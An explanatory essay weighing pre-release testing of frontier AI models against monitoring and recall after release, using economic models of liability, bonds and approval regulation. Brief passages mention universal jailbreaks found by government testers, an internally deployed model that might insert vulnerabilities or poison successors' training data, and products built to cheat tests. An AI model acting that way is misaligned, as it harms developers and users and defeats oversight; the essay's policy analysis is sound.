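# Testing AI Systems Before Release versus Monitoring and Recalling Them Afterwards

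## Two ways to keep a dangerous AI system out of use

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A single model can write software, answer medical questions and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of these abilities are dangerous if misused, and a model can also cause harm that nobody asked for. Developers and governments have two basic ways to keep a dangerous model out of use. They can test its abilities, behaviour and safeguards before release (pre-deployment evaluation) and withhold it if the results are bad. Or they can release it, collect and review evidence of its behaviour and any harm it causes (post-deployment monitoring), and withdraw it if problems appear.

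Developers can both test a system before release and monitor or recall it afterwards, and they already do some of each. People disagree about how much evidence of safety a developer should have to show before release, and how much can be left to correction afterwards. Much of this depends on when in a model's life somebody can stop it.

### From training to retirement

Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science written for policymakers. In pre-training, the developer spends weeks or months running billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data through the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Post-training then steers the model towards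 the behaviour the developer wants, with engineers alternating between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. The developer can abandon the run at any moment. A government can intervene more bluntly by restricting the chips and data that pre-training depends on, but policymakers know little about how companies build most of the advanced models.

The developer's own staff often get the model next, before any customer, so a test "before release" may well come after the model has been used a good deal inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that do privileged work inside a company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure. If such a model pursued aims its developer did not intend, or if an attacker had tampered with it,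 it could insert vulnerabilities into code or poison the training data of its successors.

At this stage the developer is usually the only one who can step in. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview's alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its developers intend) before using the model more widely inside the company as an agent. Anthropic describes the procedure and its limitations in the model's system card, the document in which a developer publishes its test results. The model passed the review, but the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use.

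Outsiders have little control over how developers use AI systems internally. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries, and the EU's code of practice calls for a description of how a developer has used its model. Charnock and colleagues note that neither specifies what information about internal use the developer must provide. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts AI developers, whose obligations begin mainly when they release a system to others, with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols and results to the US regulator before and during testing.

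The next step is pre-deployment evaluation. The developer's staff do most of it, sometimes with private testers or government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Charnock and colleagues describe how British and American government teams, with access to non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, found universal jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards for all kinds of requests). The companies then used these findings to strengthen the safeguards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers respond differently when tests show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Some treat this as a reason to withhold the model or stop development, while others call for stronger safeguards and allow the release to go ahead.

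It is unsettled whether a government can also block a system at this point. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies might not give the British institute their new models to test, which suggests that its access depends largely on their consent. The next month, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a new American framework as a de facto licensing system for AI models. The administration had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered.

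A developer that is fully or partly satisfied with a model may start with a staged rollout, in which it releases the model to a small or restricted group and widens the group as evidence comes in. Anthropic at first kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at hacking. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that general access would have given attackers previously unknown flaws in essentially all the software on Earth. Stopping a model is easier while it has few users, because the developer can reach all of them and not many depend on it yet.

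General release makes stopping harder, though the choice is still wider than on or off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list five groups of measures a developer can take after release:

- block particular users, or allow only approved ones;
- cap how often people can use the model;
- remove features or filter outputs;
- forbid certain uses, such as high-stakes ones;
- shut the model down.

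Some people worry that withdrawing an AI system after release gets harder with time. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before other businesses had built much on either. A company whose model is built into thousands of other products will hesitate longer to withdraw it.

A model can also change after release. Developers update it, connect it to new tools and raise its usage limits, and outsiders find ways to get more out of it. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company only raises the number of requests a user may make per hour. This makes autonomous agents practical, and some of them end up in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The original tests would not have covered any of this. Each substantial update is therefore another chance to require a new evaluation or refuse the change.

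Retirement is the last step, in which the developer takes an old model out of service and may also destroy its weights. For some models, though, retirement is not the developer's decision.

### Hosted models, open weights and taking a model back

A hosted model runs on servers its developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet without receiving its weights. An open-weight model's weights can be downloaded, copied and run by anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven gradations between full secrecy and full openness, but for stopping a model, what matters is whether people can download the weights. A host can push a fix to all users at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can publish a fix but can't make anyone install it. Download sites can delete their copies, which deters casual misusers, but a determined one can still use a copy that someone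 else has kept.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore restrict their whole scheme to models whose developer, or another party upstream, controls access. At least for the most dangerous abilities, anyone who proposes to release a model first and correct it later is assuming that the model is hosted. If someone steals a copy of a hosted model's weights, its developer is in much the same position as one that released them openly.

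Rollback, withdrawal and recall are easy to confuse. A rollback returns users to an earlier version, and helps only if that version lacks the fault. A withdrawal ends access to a released model, whoever makes the decision. For example, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled Claude Fable 5 for all its customers after a government order. A recall is a withdrawal meant to reach every copy users already have, often on an authority's order. Withdrawal and recall are nearly the same for a hosted model, since shutting off the servers ends access for everyone. If the weights are open, the developer can stop offering the download but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

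The EU's AI Act distinguishes withdrawal from recall slightly differently. *Article 3* defines withdrawal as keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall covers systems that organisations already have, and includes "disabling the use" of them. Switching off a hosted system for existing customers is therefore closer to a recall under the Act, even if everyone involved calls it a withdrawal. *Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model withdraw it, recall it or restrict its supply.

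### False passes and false alarms

Many countries require cars to pass a regular safety inspection. An inspector can mistakenly pass a car with dangerous brakes or fail a car with sound ones. Suppose 1,000 cars come in and 20 of them are dangerous. An inspector who catches nine in ten of the dangerous cars and wrongly fails one in twenty of the others will stop 18 dangerous cars, let 2 through, and fail 49 safe ones. Most of the cars that fail are safe, even though the inspector is fairly accurate.

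A test gives a false pass when it clears a dangerous model and a false alarm when it fails a safe one. Raising the pass mark reduces false passes but increases false alarms, and only a better test reduces both. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 at first in 2019 looks in hindsight like a false alarm, and Mowshowitz calls the model harmless but the concern at the time highly reasonable. A false pass may be tolerable if somebody notices the harm within days and the developer can switch the model off, but not if the weights are on a hundred thousand hard drives.

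A product can be designed to cheat a test. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company sold cars that ran cleanly in the official test and dirtily on the road. The paper also argues that, even without cheating, many of the behaviours that matter most appear only after release, as users change their habits, data drift and new uses emerge. Monitoring is difficult too, because a developer that finds a fault in a running system must fix it quickly, without time to retrain the model from scratch.

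### What a regulator can learn from a buyer

Buyers have long faced a version of this problem. Consider a homeowner who wants a new roof but cannot tell a good roofer from a bad one. She can screen roofers by asking for references, looking at earlier jobs or hiring a surveyor. She can ask for a bond, which is money the roofer or a guarantor puts up and loses if the work fails. She can pay in stages, such as a third when the old roof is off, with each payment due only once she can see the agreed result. She can also include a right to end the contract early. The last three options make it less important to pick the right roofer at the start. Economists have worked out fairly exact conditions under which a buyer should rely more on these options and screen less.

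A regulator is at the same basic disadvantage with an AI developer, which knows more than the regulator does about the model and about how hard its staff looked for problems. The regulator also has counterparts to all four tools. It can require an evaluation, make the developer put up money against future harm, let access widen in steps, or keep the power to order a withdrawal.

But a regulator doesn't pay the developer. Much of the homeowner's power comes from the money she still owes, which she can withhold without anyone's cooperation if she is unhappy. The developer's money comes from its customers, who keep paying for as long as the model is available. A regulator that wants to copy staged payment can only grant permission in stages, and to stop the model it has to issue an order, backed by legal authority, which the developer must then carry out.

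The harm also falls on people other than the customer. A homeowner who hires a roofer has every reason to check the work and complain early, because she will suffer if the roof leaks. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted cyberattack didn't choose the model, may never learn which model it was, and has no contract with anyone who built it. Developer and customer can both be happy with a product that injures a stranger. The customer then lacks the usual incentive to inspect the product closely, and someone else has to decide how large a bond would cover the stranger's loss.

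A regulator that orders a hosted model off the market also cuts off every business that relies on it. Banning an open-weight model may hardly affect its use, because people can keep running copies they have already downloaded.

Supporters of four views of AI governance draw different lessons from this. The first view is that developers should need approval before releasing a system. The second is that they should release it, monitor it and correct problems. The third is that they should have to put money at stake, so that the risk of losing it gives them much of their reason to be careful. The fourth is that systems should be released in stages, with a standing right to stop. Supporters disagree partly about values, but also about four questions of fact: how reliable evaluations are, whether anyone notices harm in time, whether a developer can undo a release, and whether someone will order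 the withdrawal of a model that should be withdrawn and the developer will obey.

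## When a buyer should rely less on screening

A homeowner who can't tell a good roofer from a bad one faces what economists call hidden quality. She also can't see how carefully he works once he is on the roof, which they call hidden effort. Screening helps her judge his quality but is much less useful for judging his effort, because a good roofer with three other jobs that week can still cut corners on hers.

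A bond helps with both problems. Suppose a careful roofer's work fails 2% of the time and a careless one's 30%, and she asks each to put up $10,000, which he forfeits if the work fails. The careful roofer expects to lose $200 and the careless one $3,000. If the job would otherwise earn either of them $1,000, the careless one stays away, and the careful one has good reason to stay careful. Staged payment mostly deals with effort, since he has to finish each part properly to get paid for it, though she also learns something about his quality from a bad first week. A right to end the contract early limits how much she can lose to either problem and makes a roofer who wants to keep the job work harder, but it doesn't help her choose whom to hire.

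With an AI developer, hidden quality might be a flaw or dangerous ability in a model that the staff know about and the regulator doesn't. Hidden effort includes how hard the developer looked for such problems, how well it guards the model's weights, and whether anyone reads the misuse reports six months after release. A pre-deployment evaluation can uncover hidden quality, but it can't determine what the company will do later.

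Often the developer doesn't know the model's quality either, and can sincerely believe that a harmful model is harmless. Bonds then don't distinguish good developers from bad ones, because both put up the money with equal confidence. The risk of losing that money still gives both a reason to check more carefully before release.

### Shavell's four factors

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, affects a company much as a bond does, except that nobody has to set money aside beforehand. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, studied when a society should rely on liability and when on safety rules that apply before harm occurs. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists four factors: who knows the risk, who can pay, who would face a lawsuit, and how much administration costs. His earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability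 and Regulation* (1983), gives a mathematical version of the argument, with examples closer to everyday life.

Someone felling a tree in his back yard knows far better than any official whether it might hit the neighbour's garage, so it makes sense to let him decide how careful to be and to charge him if he gets it wrong. Officials are better placed to judge a danger when doing so takes expert medical or ecological knowledge.

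Liability works badly on people who can't pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party judgment-proof if it can't pay in full what a court finds it liable for. A firm with $1 million in assets has no more to lose from causing $1 billion of harm than from causing $1 million. Liability also works badly if nobody will sue. A person with lung cancer may never learn whether to blame the workplace, medical x-rays or bad luck, and some harms are spread so thinly that no single victim would sue.

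Liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone is harmed, while a regulator has to check every firm, including the many that would never have harmed anyone.

In the 1983 analysis, each party chooses how much to spend on care. The ideal amount minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm from an accident. Under liability, a party ignores any harm beyond its own assets and discounts the rest by the chance that nobody sues. A party with $60,000 in assets and an even chance of being sued treats a possible harm of $100,000 as $30,000, so it spends too little. A regulator can require more, but it knows only how harms are distributed across the group, so it sets one standard for everybody, which is too strict for the safest parties and too lax for the most dangerous.

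Shavell then gives a numerical example in which harms range evenly from $10,000 to $100,000. Regulation alone should require about $86 of care from everyone. If parties have $80,000 each and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, liability alone does better than that rule. Using both does better still, and the required minimum drops to $70 because liability already leads all but the least dangerous parties to take more care than that. If parties have only $60,000 and face a 50% chance of a lawsuit, regulation alone is best and adding liability doesn't improve the outcome.

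So a safety rule can set a fairly low minimum, provided that the threat of liability has some effect on firms. For AI, whether it does seems to depend on the harm. A chatbot that gives one customer ruinous advice is a bit like the tree and the garage, because the customer knows who made it and a large developer can pay. A model that helps someone cause a mass-casualty attack is more like Shavell's dam collapses and nuclear accidents, where the loss can exceed everything the responsible firm owns. The developer probably knows most about its own model in both cases, but a government may know more about the attackers, and Shavell shows that the case for regulation is stronger where officials know of a risk that firms underestimate.

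Shavell's regulator can observe care directly, but a regulator who tests AI models sees only the results, some of which are misleading. Shavell also leaves out what everyone learns over time, and most of the argument for releasing first and correcting later depends on that learning.

### Testing first and learning afterwards

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) presents a theory of how people learn whether a product is good or bad for society. Nobody knows for certain, including the firm that makes it. People have only a probability that it is good, which rises and falls as evidence comes in.

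Before launch, the product earns nothing, and whoever is in charge can at any moment abandon it, pay for more experiments or launch it. After launch, people's use of the product provides free evidence, though perhaps at a different speed than experiments did. Society gains from a good product or loses from a bad one for as long as it stays on the market. If enough bad news accumulates, someone withdraws the product permanently.

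An ideal planner needs three cut-offs for the probability that a product is good. With invented figures, she might abandon a product before launch if the probability falls to 20%, launch it if the probability reaches 80%, and withdraw it after launch if the probability drops back to 50%. The withdrawal cut-off is never below the abandonment cut-off or above the launch cut-off. At 40%, she would therefore withdraw a launched product but still test an unlaunched one. Testing a bad product in a laboratory costs only the price of the test, while learning from customers also exposes them to any harm the product does. That is why she pays for tests even though launching would give her evidence for free.

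A real firm left to itself would skip all of this. Henry and colleagues assume that it earns the same from a bad product as from a good one, because customers can't make sense of the technical evidence. It would therefore launch at once and never withdraw the product. It may also not be paid for some of the good its product does. For example, nobody pays a vaccine maker for the infections that its customers don't pass on.

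Henry and colleagues compare three ways of correcting the firm:

- Under liability, the firm pays for every day that a bad product stays on the market. If it also collects the full benefit of a good product, charging it for the full harm makes it behave exactly like the planner. If it collects only part of the benefit, full liability makes it abandon and withdraw products too readily, so the best charge is lower than the harm.
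- Under withdrawal regulation, the firm launches when it likes and an authority orders the product off the market once the evidence is bad enough. The firm keeps whatever it earned from a bad product until then. It is therefore willing to go on testing doubtful products for longer than it would under a liability charge that led to withdrawal at the same point.
- Under authorisation, the authority controls both launch and withdrawal. The firm still decides how much testing to pay for before it gives up.

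Approval should sometimes be lenient because the firm decides whether to keep testing a product or drop it. Suppose the authority insists on 80%, as the planner would. The firm pays the whole cost of reaching 80% but collects only part of the benefit, so it drops some products that the planner would have kept testing. If the authority accepts 75% instead, firms keep testing more of the promising products, and the authority loses little on each launch because a product at 75% is nearly as good a bet as one at 80%. Withdrawing products slightly later than the planner would has the same effect.

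"Lenient" here means less demanding than a planner who ran the tests herself would be, so a lenient standard can still be hard to meet. The argument applies only where firms would otherwise develop too little. Firms that collect most of the benefit and bear little of the harm develop too much, and the best policy then keeps both cut-offs at the planner's level and adds liability to restrain them. An authority that can't use liability should be stricter than the planner. Anyone who cites this theory in favour of light approval for frontier models has to argue that developers are building too few of them, which is hard to believe at the current pace. The best reply is probably that fierce competition passes most of the benefit on to users, and Henry and colleagues do expect competition to push towards leniency.

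Henry and colleagues also think real regulators roughly fit the theory, but the fit looks loose. Aircraft certification seems lenient. One American manufacturer approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft, and the Boeing 737 MAX went from first flight to certification in 394 days. The MAX's later crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia make it a poor argument for leniency. Drug approval is harder to call lenient, since drugs take an average of twelve years to get from pre-clinical testing to approval. Henry and colleagues point to weak surveillance after approval as the lenient part, and add that research subsidies reduce the need for lenient approval.

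The theory also bears on whether official approval should protect a firm from later lawsuits. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that approval protected the maker of a medical device, but in 2009 that it did not protect the maker of a drug. Henry and colleagues argue that this protection makes sense only if firms collect so little of the benefit that they need encouragement. An AI licence would raise the same issue, and developers would probably ask for protection in return for submitting to one.

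Several of the assumptions matter for AI. The main version assumes that all test results are public. In an earlier draft, Henry and colleagues let only the firm see the results and allowed it to misreport them, and found that a fine for lying can partly replace liability. They also assume that the authority wants what is best for society and has the expertise to pursue it. In the main version, liability builds up day by day, so a firm with a bad product has a reason to withdraw it. If the harm comes as a single disaster, the firm owes the money whether or not it withdraws the product afterwards, so the authority has to force the withdrawal.

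### When undoing a release is costly

Withdrawal is free in the main version of that theory. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) add a cost of withdrawal in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*. Their main example is a merger, which a competition authority can block in advance or break up later at some expense. Their model has two periods. The regulator first decides whether to allow a project without knowing how it will turn out. If the firm goes ahead, everyone finds out during the first period. The regulator can then let the project run through the second period or order the firm to undo it at the firm's expense. The regulator counts that expense as a cost to society, because the firm is part of society.

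Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project is equally likely to bring society a gain of 6 a year or a loss of 10, and that it takes a year to find out which. On average it loses 2 a year, so a regulator who could decide only once would refuse it. But suppose the regulator can reconsider after the first year, when the project has five more years to run. A good project will bring in another 30, and the regulator can undo a bad one. Allowing the project is then worth −2 for the first year, plus half of 30, minus half the cost of undoing it, so the regulator should allow it unless undoing it would cost more than 26.

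Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove the general version. If the firm wants to go ahead, a regulator should block a project in advance only if it does harm on average and undoing it would cost more than some threshold. The threshold is higher the longer the project will run after its effects are known, and the more uncertain those effects are. If two projects have the same average effect, regulators should be more willing to allow the one with the wider range of outcomes, because they can keep it if it turns out well and cancel it if it doesn't.

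That goes against the common instinct to hold uncertain things back, and it depends on how well the regulator can cancel. If a dangerous AI model would do most of its damage in the first month, before anyone understood what was happening, cancelling it in the second month would prevent little of the damage. More uncertainty can then mean only more risk, and waiting before an irreversible step makes more sense.

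When undoing a project is expensive, the regulator will also leave moderately harmful projects in place. If undoing costs 20 and five years remain, he will keep a project that loses society 3 a year, because the remaining loss is only 15, even though he now wishes he had refused it.

Sometimes the regulator should promise never to review a project again, because the threat of a later reversal, which the firm would have to pay for, can deter the firm from a project that would have been good for society on average. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give a numerical example, with their figures multiplied by 100 here. Society's result per period is equally likely to be anything from a loss of 50 to a gain of 100, undoing the project costs 50, and the second period counts for twice as much as the first. The example also assumes that the firm gains most when society's result is worst.

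At one profit level in the range studied, the firm expects to earn about 11 without a regulator's review and to lose about 4 with one. It therefore won't start the project if there will be a review, and society gets nothing. If the regulator promises not to review, society can expect 75. A review would raise that to 79 if the firm went ahead anyway, so the promise gives up only 4, far less than society would lose without the project.

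Such a promise can make sense if the project is good on average, the firm would profit if left alone, and society gains more than the firm in the cases where the regulator would let the project continue. The promise is hard to recommend for frontier models. The loss from it is small in the example because the worst outcome is only half as bad as the best outcome is good, but if a catastrophe is possible, the loss could be far more than 4.

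Where feasible, Ottaviani and Wickelgren would rather keep the review and compensate the firm if a reversal goes against it. The regulator could also promise a gentler review, but outsiders would struggle to check that he had kept his word, though they can easily see whether he reversed a project he had approved.

The prospect of review also changes how firms behave after they get permission. A merged company may keep prices lower than it otherwise would to show that its merger was harmless, benefiting customers. It may also make the merger harder to undo. Facebook bought WhatsApp with regulators' approval in 2014 and later began integrating the two platforms, which would make them harder to separate. An AI developer could similarly encourage hospitals, banks and government departments to build on a model quickly. This might be ordinary salesmanship, but it would still make the model harder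 to withdraw.

### How much a test adds to recall

How good does a test have to be if a regulator can also recall a model? The following illustration uses invented numbers:

- A share p = 0.1 of new AI models is dangerous.
- Releasing a safe model is worth B = 10 to society, and releasing a dangerous one costs L = 100.
- A test before release catches a share s of the dangerous models and wrongly fails a share f = 0.1 of the safe ones.
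- Recall averts a share r of the loss from a dangerous model.

With neither a test nor recall, the average release is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so society would be slightly better off without any of these models. Recall raises that value to 7 if it averts 80% of the loss, and to 2 if it averts 30%.

Adding the test stops a share p × s of all models that are dangerous and get caught. Each of them would have done damage of (1 − r) × L in spite of recall. The test also blocks a share (1 − p) × f of all models that are safe, and society loses B on each. If the test itself costs nothing to run, adding it pays when

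p × s × (1 − r) × L > (1 − p) × f × B

The right-hand side is 0.9. For a test that catches only half of the dangerous models (s = 0.5), the left-hand side is 5 × (1 − r).

| Share of the loss that recall averts (r) | Value with recall alone | What the test adds | Value with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | −0.65 | 7.85 |

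The same poor test adds 2.6 when recall is weak and only 0.1 when recall is strong. Once recall prevents more than 82% of the loss, the test does more harm than good. A poor test is therefore worth dropping only if recall works well. When recall is weak, even a test that misses half of the dangerous models is well worth having.

Whether this test is worth running also depends on the other numbers. If only one model in a hundred were dangerous, the test would not be worth running even without recall. If the loss from that one model were 10,000 instead of 100, the test would be worth running unless recall averted about 98% or more of the loss.

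The calculation also assumes that recall works equally well on the models that the test catches and on those that it misses. That could easily be wrong, because the test may catch only crude dangers, which users would have reported within a day anyway. If recall would have averted 95% of the loss from the models that the test catches, the test isn't worth its false alarms, however badly recall does on the rest. A test is most useful if it catches dangers that people are slow to notice after release, or that do their damage all at once.

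The calculations so far assume that recall makes no mistakes. Suppose the authorities wrongly recall one safe model in five, early enough to wipe out its whole benefit. With r = 0.8, the value of recall alone falls from 7 to 5.2. The test now adds 0.28 instead of 0.1, because the authorities would have wrongly recalled some of the safe models it blocks anyway. Mistaken recalls therefore slightly increase the value that testing adds, even though they make the whole system worth less.

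A regulator who recalls models more readily will usually avert more harm but also recall more safe models by mistake. In this example, without the test, averting one more percentage point of the loss gains 0.1, and wrongly recalling one more percentage point of the safe models loses 0.09, so a one-point increase in both brings little net benefit. The trade-off is worse if businesses have built on the model, because a mistaken recall then forces them to rebuild as well as depriving them of the benefit they were getting.

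### Conditions for moving away from screening

Five conditions favour relying less on screening and more on bonds, staged payments and termination rights. One of them, a noisy test, gives the buyer a reason to look for alternatives, and the other four determine whether those alternatives will work.

- The test is noisy. It passes many bad products or fails many good ones, and improving it would cost more than it's worth.
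- Outcomes are verifiable. The buyer can show, to a court if necessary, that the product failed and who supplied it. Bonds and staged payments depend on this. It is easy with a leaking roof and hard with a cyberattack in which an AI model may have played some part.
- The supplier is able to pay. Otherwise the threat of paying deters too little, unless somebody has put up enough money in advance.
- The loss can be stopped. The harm builds up slowly enough for someone to notice it and end it while most of it still lies ahead. A termination right is worth little after a single disaster, or after people have downloaded copies that nobody can take back.
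- The buyer will act. A homeowner who can't face living under a tarpaulin may go on paying a bad roofer, and he may well guess that she will. A regulator is in a similar position if half the country's hospitals rely on the model he ought to withdraw.

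## The case for approval before release

The case for approving frontier models before release rests largely on the concern that even a successful recall can come too late. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models in the US, opens with an example from 1937, when the drug company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid version of a common treatment for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had checked whether it was poisonous. About a month later, doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, and an outside laboratory found that the medicine contained a chemical used as antifreeze. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to get it back. They recovered all 234 gallons that were left, but by then more than 100 people had died.

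The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The example slightly overstates the case for approving AI models before release, because a simple toxicity test would have caught the problem, and nobody has an equally simple test for a dangerous AI model.

### Why supporters want a gate

Developers know more about their models than officials do. Under a system of liability or recall, officials have to find out what is wrong with a product, often from its victims. Under approval, a developer can't sell a product until it has shown officials evidence, so it has a strong reason to collect it and to invent better tests. In 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the US Senate that his company supported "pre-deployment risk assessments" as part of licensing. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, told senators that "we need a licensing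 regime" and guarantees of security before deployment.

Developers also have to return to regulators for approval of their next model. *Certified Safe* argues that a company caught cheating could quickly fall behind, because officials would examine its next model more slowly and suspiciously, and rivals overtake every leading model within about a year. Aircraft makers seek approval for new designs much less often, which may help explain why Boeing was willing to mislead regulators about the 737 MAX.

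Supporters also argue that money can't repair some harms. A developer and its customers collect most of the gains from a powerful model, while the risk of a catastrophe is spread over everyone else. *Certified Safe* concludes that only direct regulation is likely to fix this. That conclusion is too hasty as an argument against liability in general, but it is persuasive about the worst cases. If a model helps somebody start an epidemic, no payment can compensate the dead, and the developer may well be unable to pay the damages it owes.

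Officials also have the most leverage before anyone depends on the product. Refusing a launch disappoints one company and its investors, but officials who order a withdrawal a year later also have to face every hospital and bank that has built on the model. *Certified Safe* treats the two powers as nearly the same, because an agency that can force a product off the market effectively controls its release. This seems wrong and undersells the case for approval, since an agency may have the legal power to order a withdrawal but not dare to use it.

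Finally, a thief can steal a model's weights as soon as training ends, even if the developer never releases the model. This is an argument for requiring approval before training starts.

### An approval scheme, checkpoint by checkpoint

*Certified Safe* describes what such a system might look like, borrowing mainly from how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs. A model's life would have five phases, and the developer would need approval from a new agency inside the Department of Energy to move from one phase to the next.

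At the ideation stage, the developer tells the agency how much computing power it plans to use for training. Only models trained with more than 10^26 operations go further in the process, though the agency can include a model below that threshold if its design is unusual. The threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, and no known model had reached it when the proposal appeared.

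A little suspicion is reasonable when large developers ask for a licensing system, because they can afford the paperwork and a newcomer may not be able to. *Certified Safe* rates each objection to approval as "shallow", "deep" or "blurry" (too uncertain to call), and rates this one shallow. Anyone who can pay for large-scale training can probably pay for an application, and the agency could subsidise those who can't.

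But the threshold won't stay high for long. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and chips get cheaper too. By one projection, training a model as capable as those at the threshold cost over $150 million in 2024 and will cost only $1 million by 2028. The agency could leave the threshold alone and miss dangerous models that need less computing power, or lower it and take on many more applicants, including small ones. *Certified Safe* rates this problem deep. The burden on small companies is therefore shallow only while the agency can avoid regulating them.

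**Before training.** The developer applies for permission to train, and its application has to cover:

- the model's design and data, and where the developer plans to deploy it;
- a timeline for training;
- predictions of what the model will be able to do at various points during training;
- safety measures for the training run;
- the security of every site that will hold the model.

A board of officials and independent experts checks all this, and pays particular attention to the predictions. A developer that overestimates how capable its system will be has to pay for security it doesn't need, while one that underestimates it may have to stop halfway through.

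The board would need people who understand frontier models, and governments struggle to hire them. About 15% of Americans work in government, but only about 5% of people with AI doctorates do. For comparison, the FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists. *Certified Safe* rates the shortage as "blurry". It suggests the board could manage if few applications are open at once, academics help, and trusted developers run many of the tests themselves.

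The proposal's assumption that a developer releases a new generation every one or two years looks dated, because leading companies now release new models every few months or faster. Letting developers run the tests is also risky, because it gives part of the agency's work to the companies it is supposed to check. Aircraft certification has the same weakness.

During training, the agency compares the model's abilities with the developer's predictions. If the model already matches the best in the world only a third of the way through, the board can pause the run until security is strong enough for a model that capable.

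During training, the agency takes the lead on a list of requirements for the finished model, called the certification basis, and the developer takes the lead on a plan of tests that would show that the model meets each one. Doing this work at this stage saves time later.

Aviation requirements are very specific. For example, a twin-engine airliner that has reached 400 feet after take-off must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2%. Officials add special conditions for unusual designs, such as the 32 for the Airbus A380. *Certified Safe* offers no full list of requirements for AI and calls writing one perhaps the hardest problem of all. Officials can write down only the dangers they have thought of, and they may assume that nothing much worse than past accidents will happen. A model could also meet every requirement separately and still fail through a combination of faults.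 Officials also have only a few years of experience with frontier AI to draw on, compared with the decades of crashes that inform aircraft rules.

**Showing compliance.** The developer runs the agreed tests and argues from the results that the model meets each requirement. The agency gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, ideally without telling the developer in advance which ones. It can also add private tests of its own. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model and redo many of the tests, or ask for permission to release it more narrowly so that some people could still use it.

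*Certified Safe* also rates this phase deep, because its value depends on the quality of the tests. If the agency is satisfied, it issues a card that specifies where and how the developer may deploy the model, and any other deployment is illegal.

A developer could still cheat by submitting one model and deploying another. It could also copy the finished model on the day training ends and secretly have its own engineers use it. The proposal rates unsanctioned deployment as deep too, and relies on whistleblowers to expose it. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, an employee defied his supervisors and told regulators about the cheating software.

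After deployment, the developer reports incidents and repeats some tests as new techniques appear. The agency carries out inspections and can suspend or revoke the approval. So even this scheme, which requires permission in advance, relies on monitoring and withdrawal to deal with problems the approval process misses.

*Certified Safe* rates twelve objections, calling three shallow, four blurry and five deep. That is candid for a document in favour of approval, and it makes the scheme look more like a research programme than something Congress could enact soon. The last deep objection is delay.

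### What waiting costs

Drug approval offers the best evidence on delay. After years of clinical trials, the FDA has six to ten months to review the application. Patients may die waiting for a drug that turns out to be safe and effective. They are harder to identify than patients killed by a bad drug, which gives officials a reason to be too cautious.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to deadlines for its reviews. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that getting drugs to market sooner gained patients the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took away at most about 56,000 years. By these estimates, the old delays did more harm than good.

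However, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. Together, the two results suggest that hiring more reviewers is a better way to shorten the wait than setting a tight deadline alone. An AI agency that struggled to hire reviewers would have to rely on the deadline.

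The comparison with drugs probably overstates the harm of delay in one respect, because people waiting for a new AI model can usually keep using the old one, while a patient with an untreatable disease has no alternative. It probably also understates the harm, because a drug can stay useful for decades but a frontier model may have only a year before something better replaces it, so a delay takes up more of the model's useful life.

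The illustration in the previous section can give a rough idea of how much this matters. There, the safe models that pass the test are worth 8.1 on average for each model submitted (0.9 × 0.9 × 10). Suppose that testing also means a 45-day wait and that a model stays useful for a year. The wait uses up about an eighth of that year and so costs about 1. (This ignores any harm that the wait prevents.)

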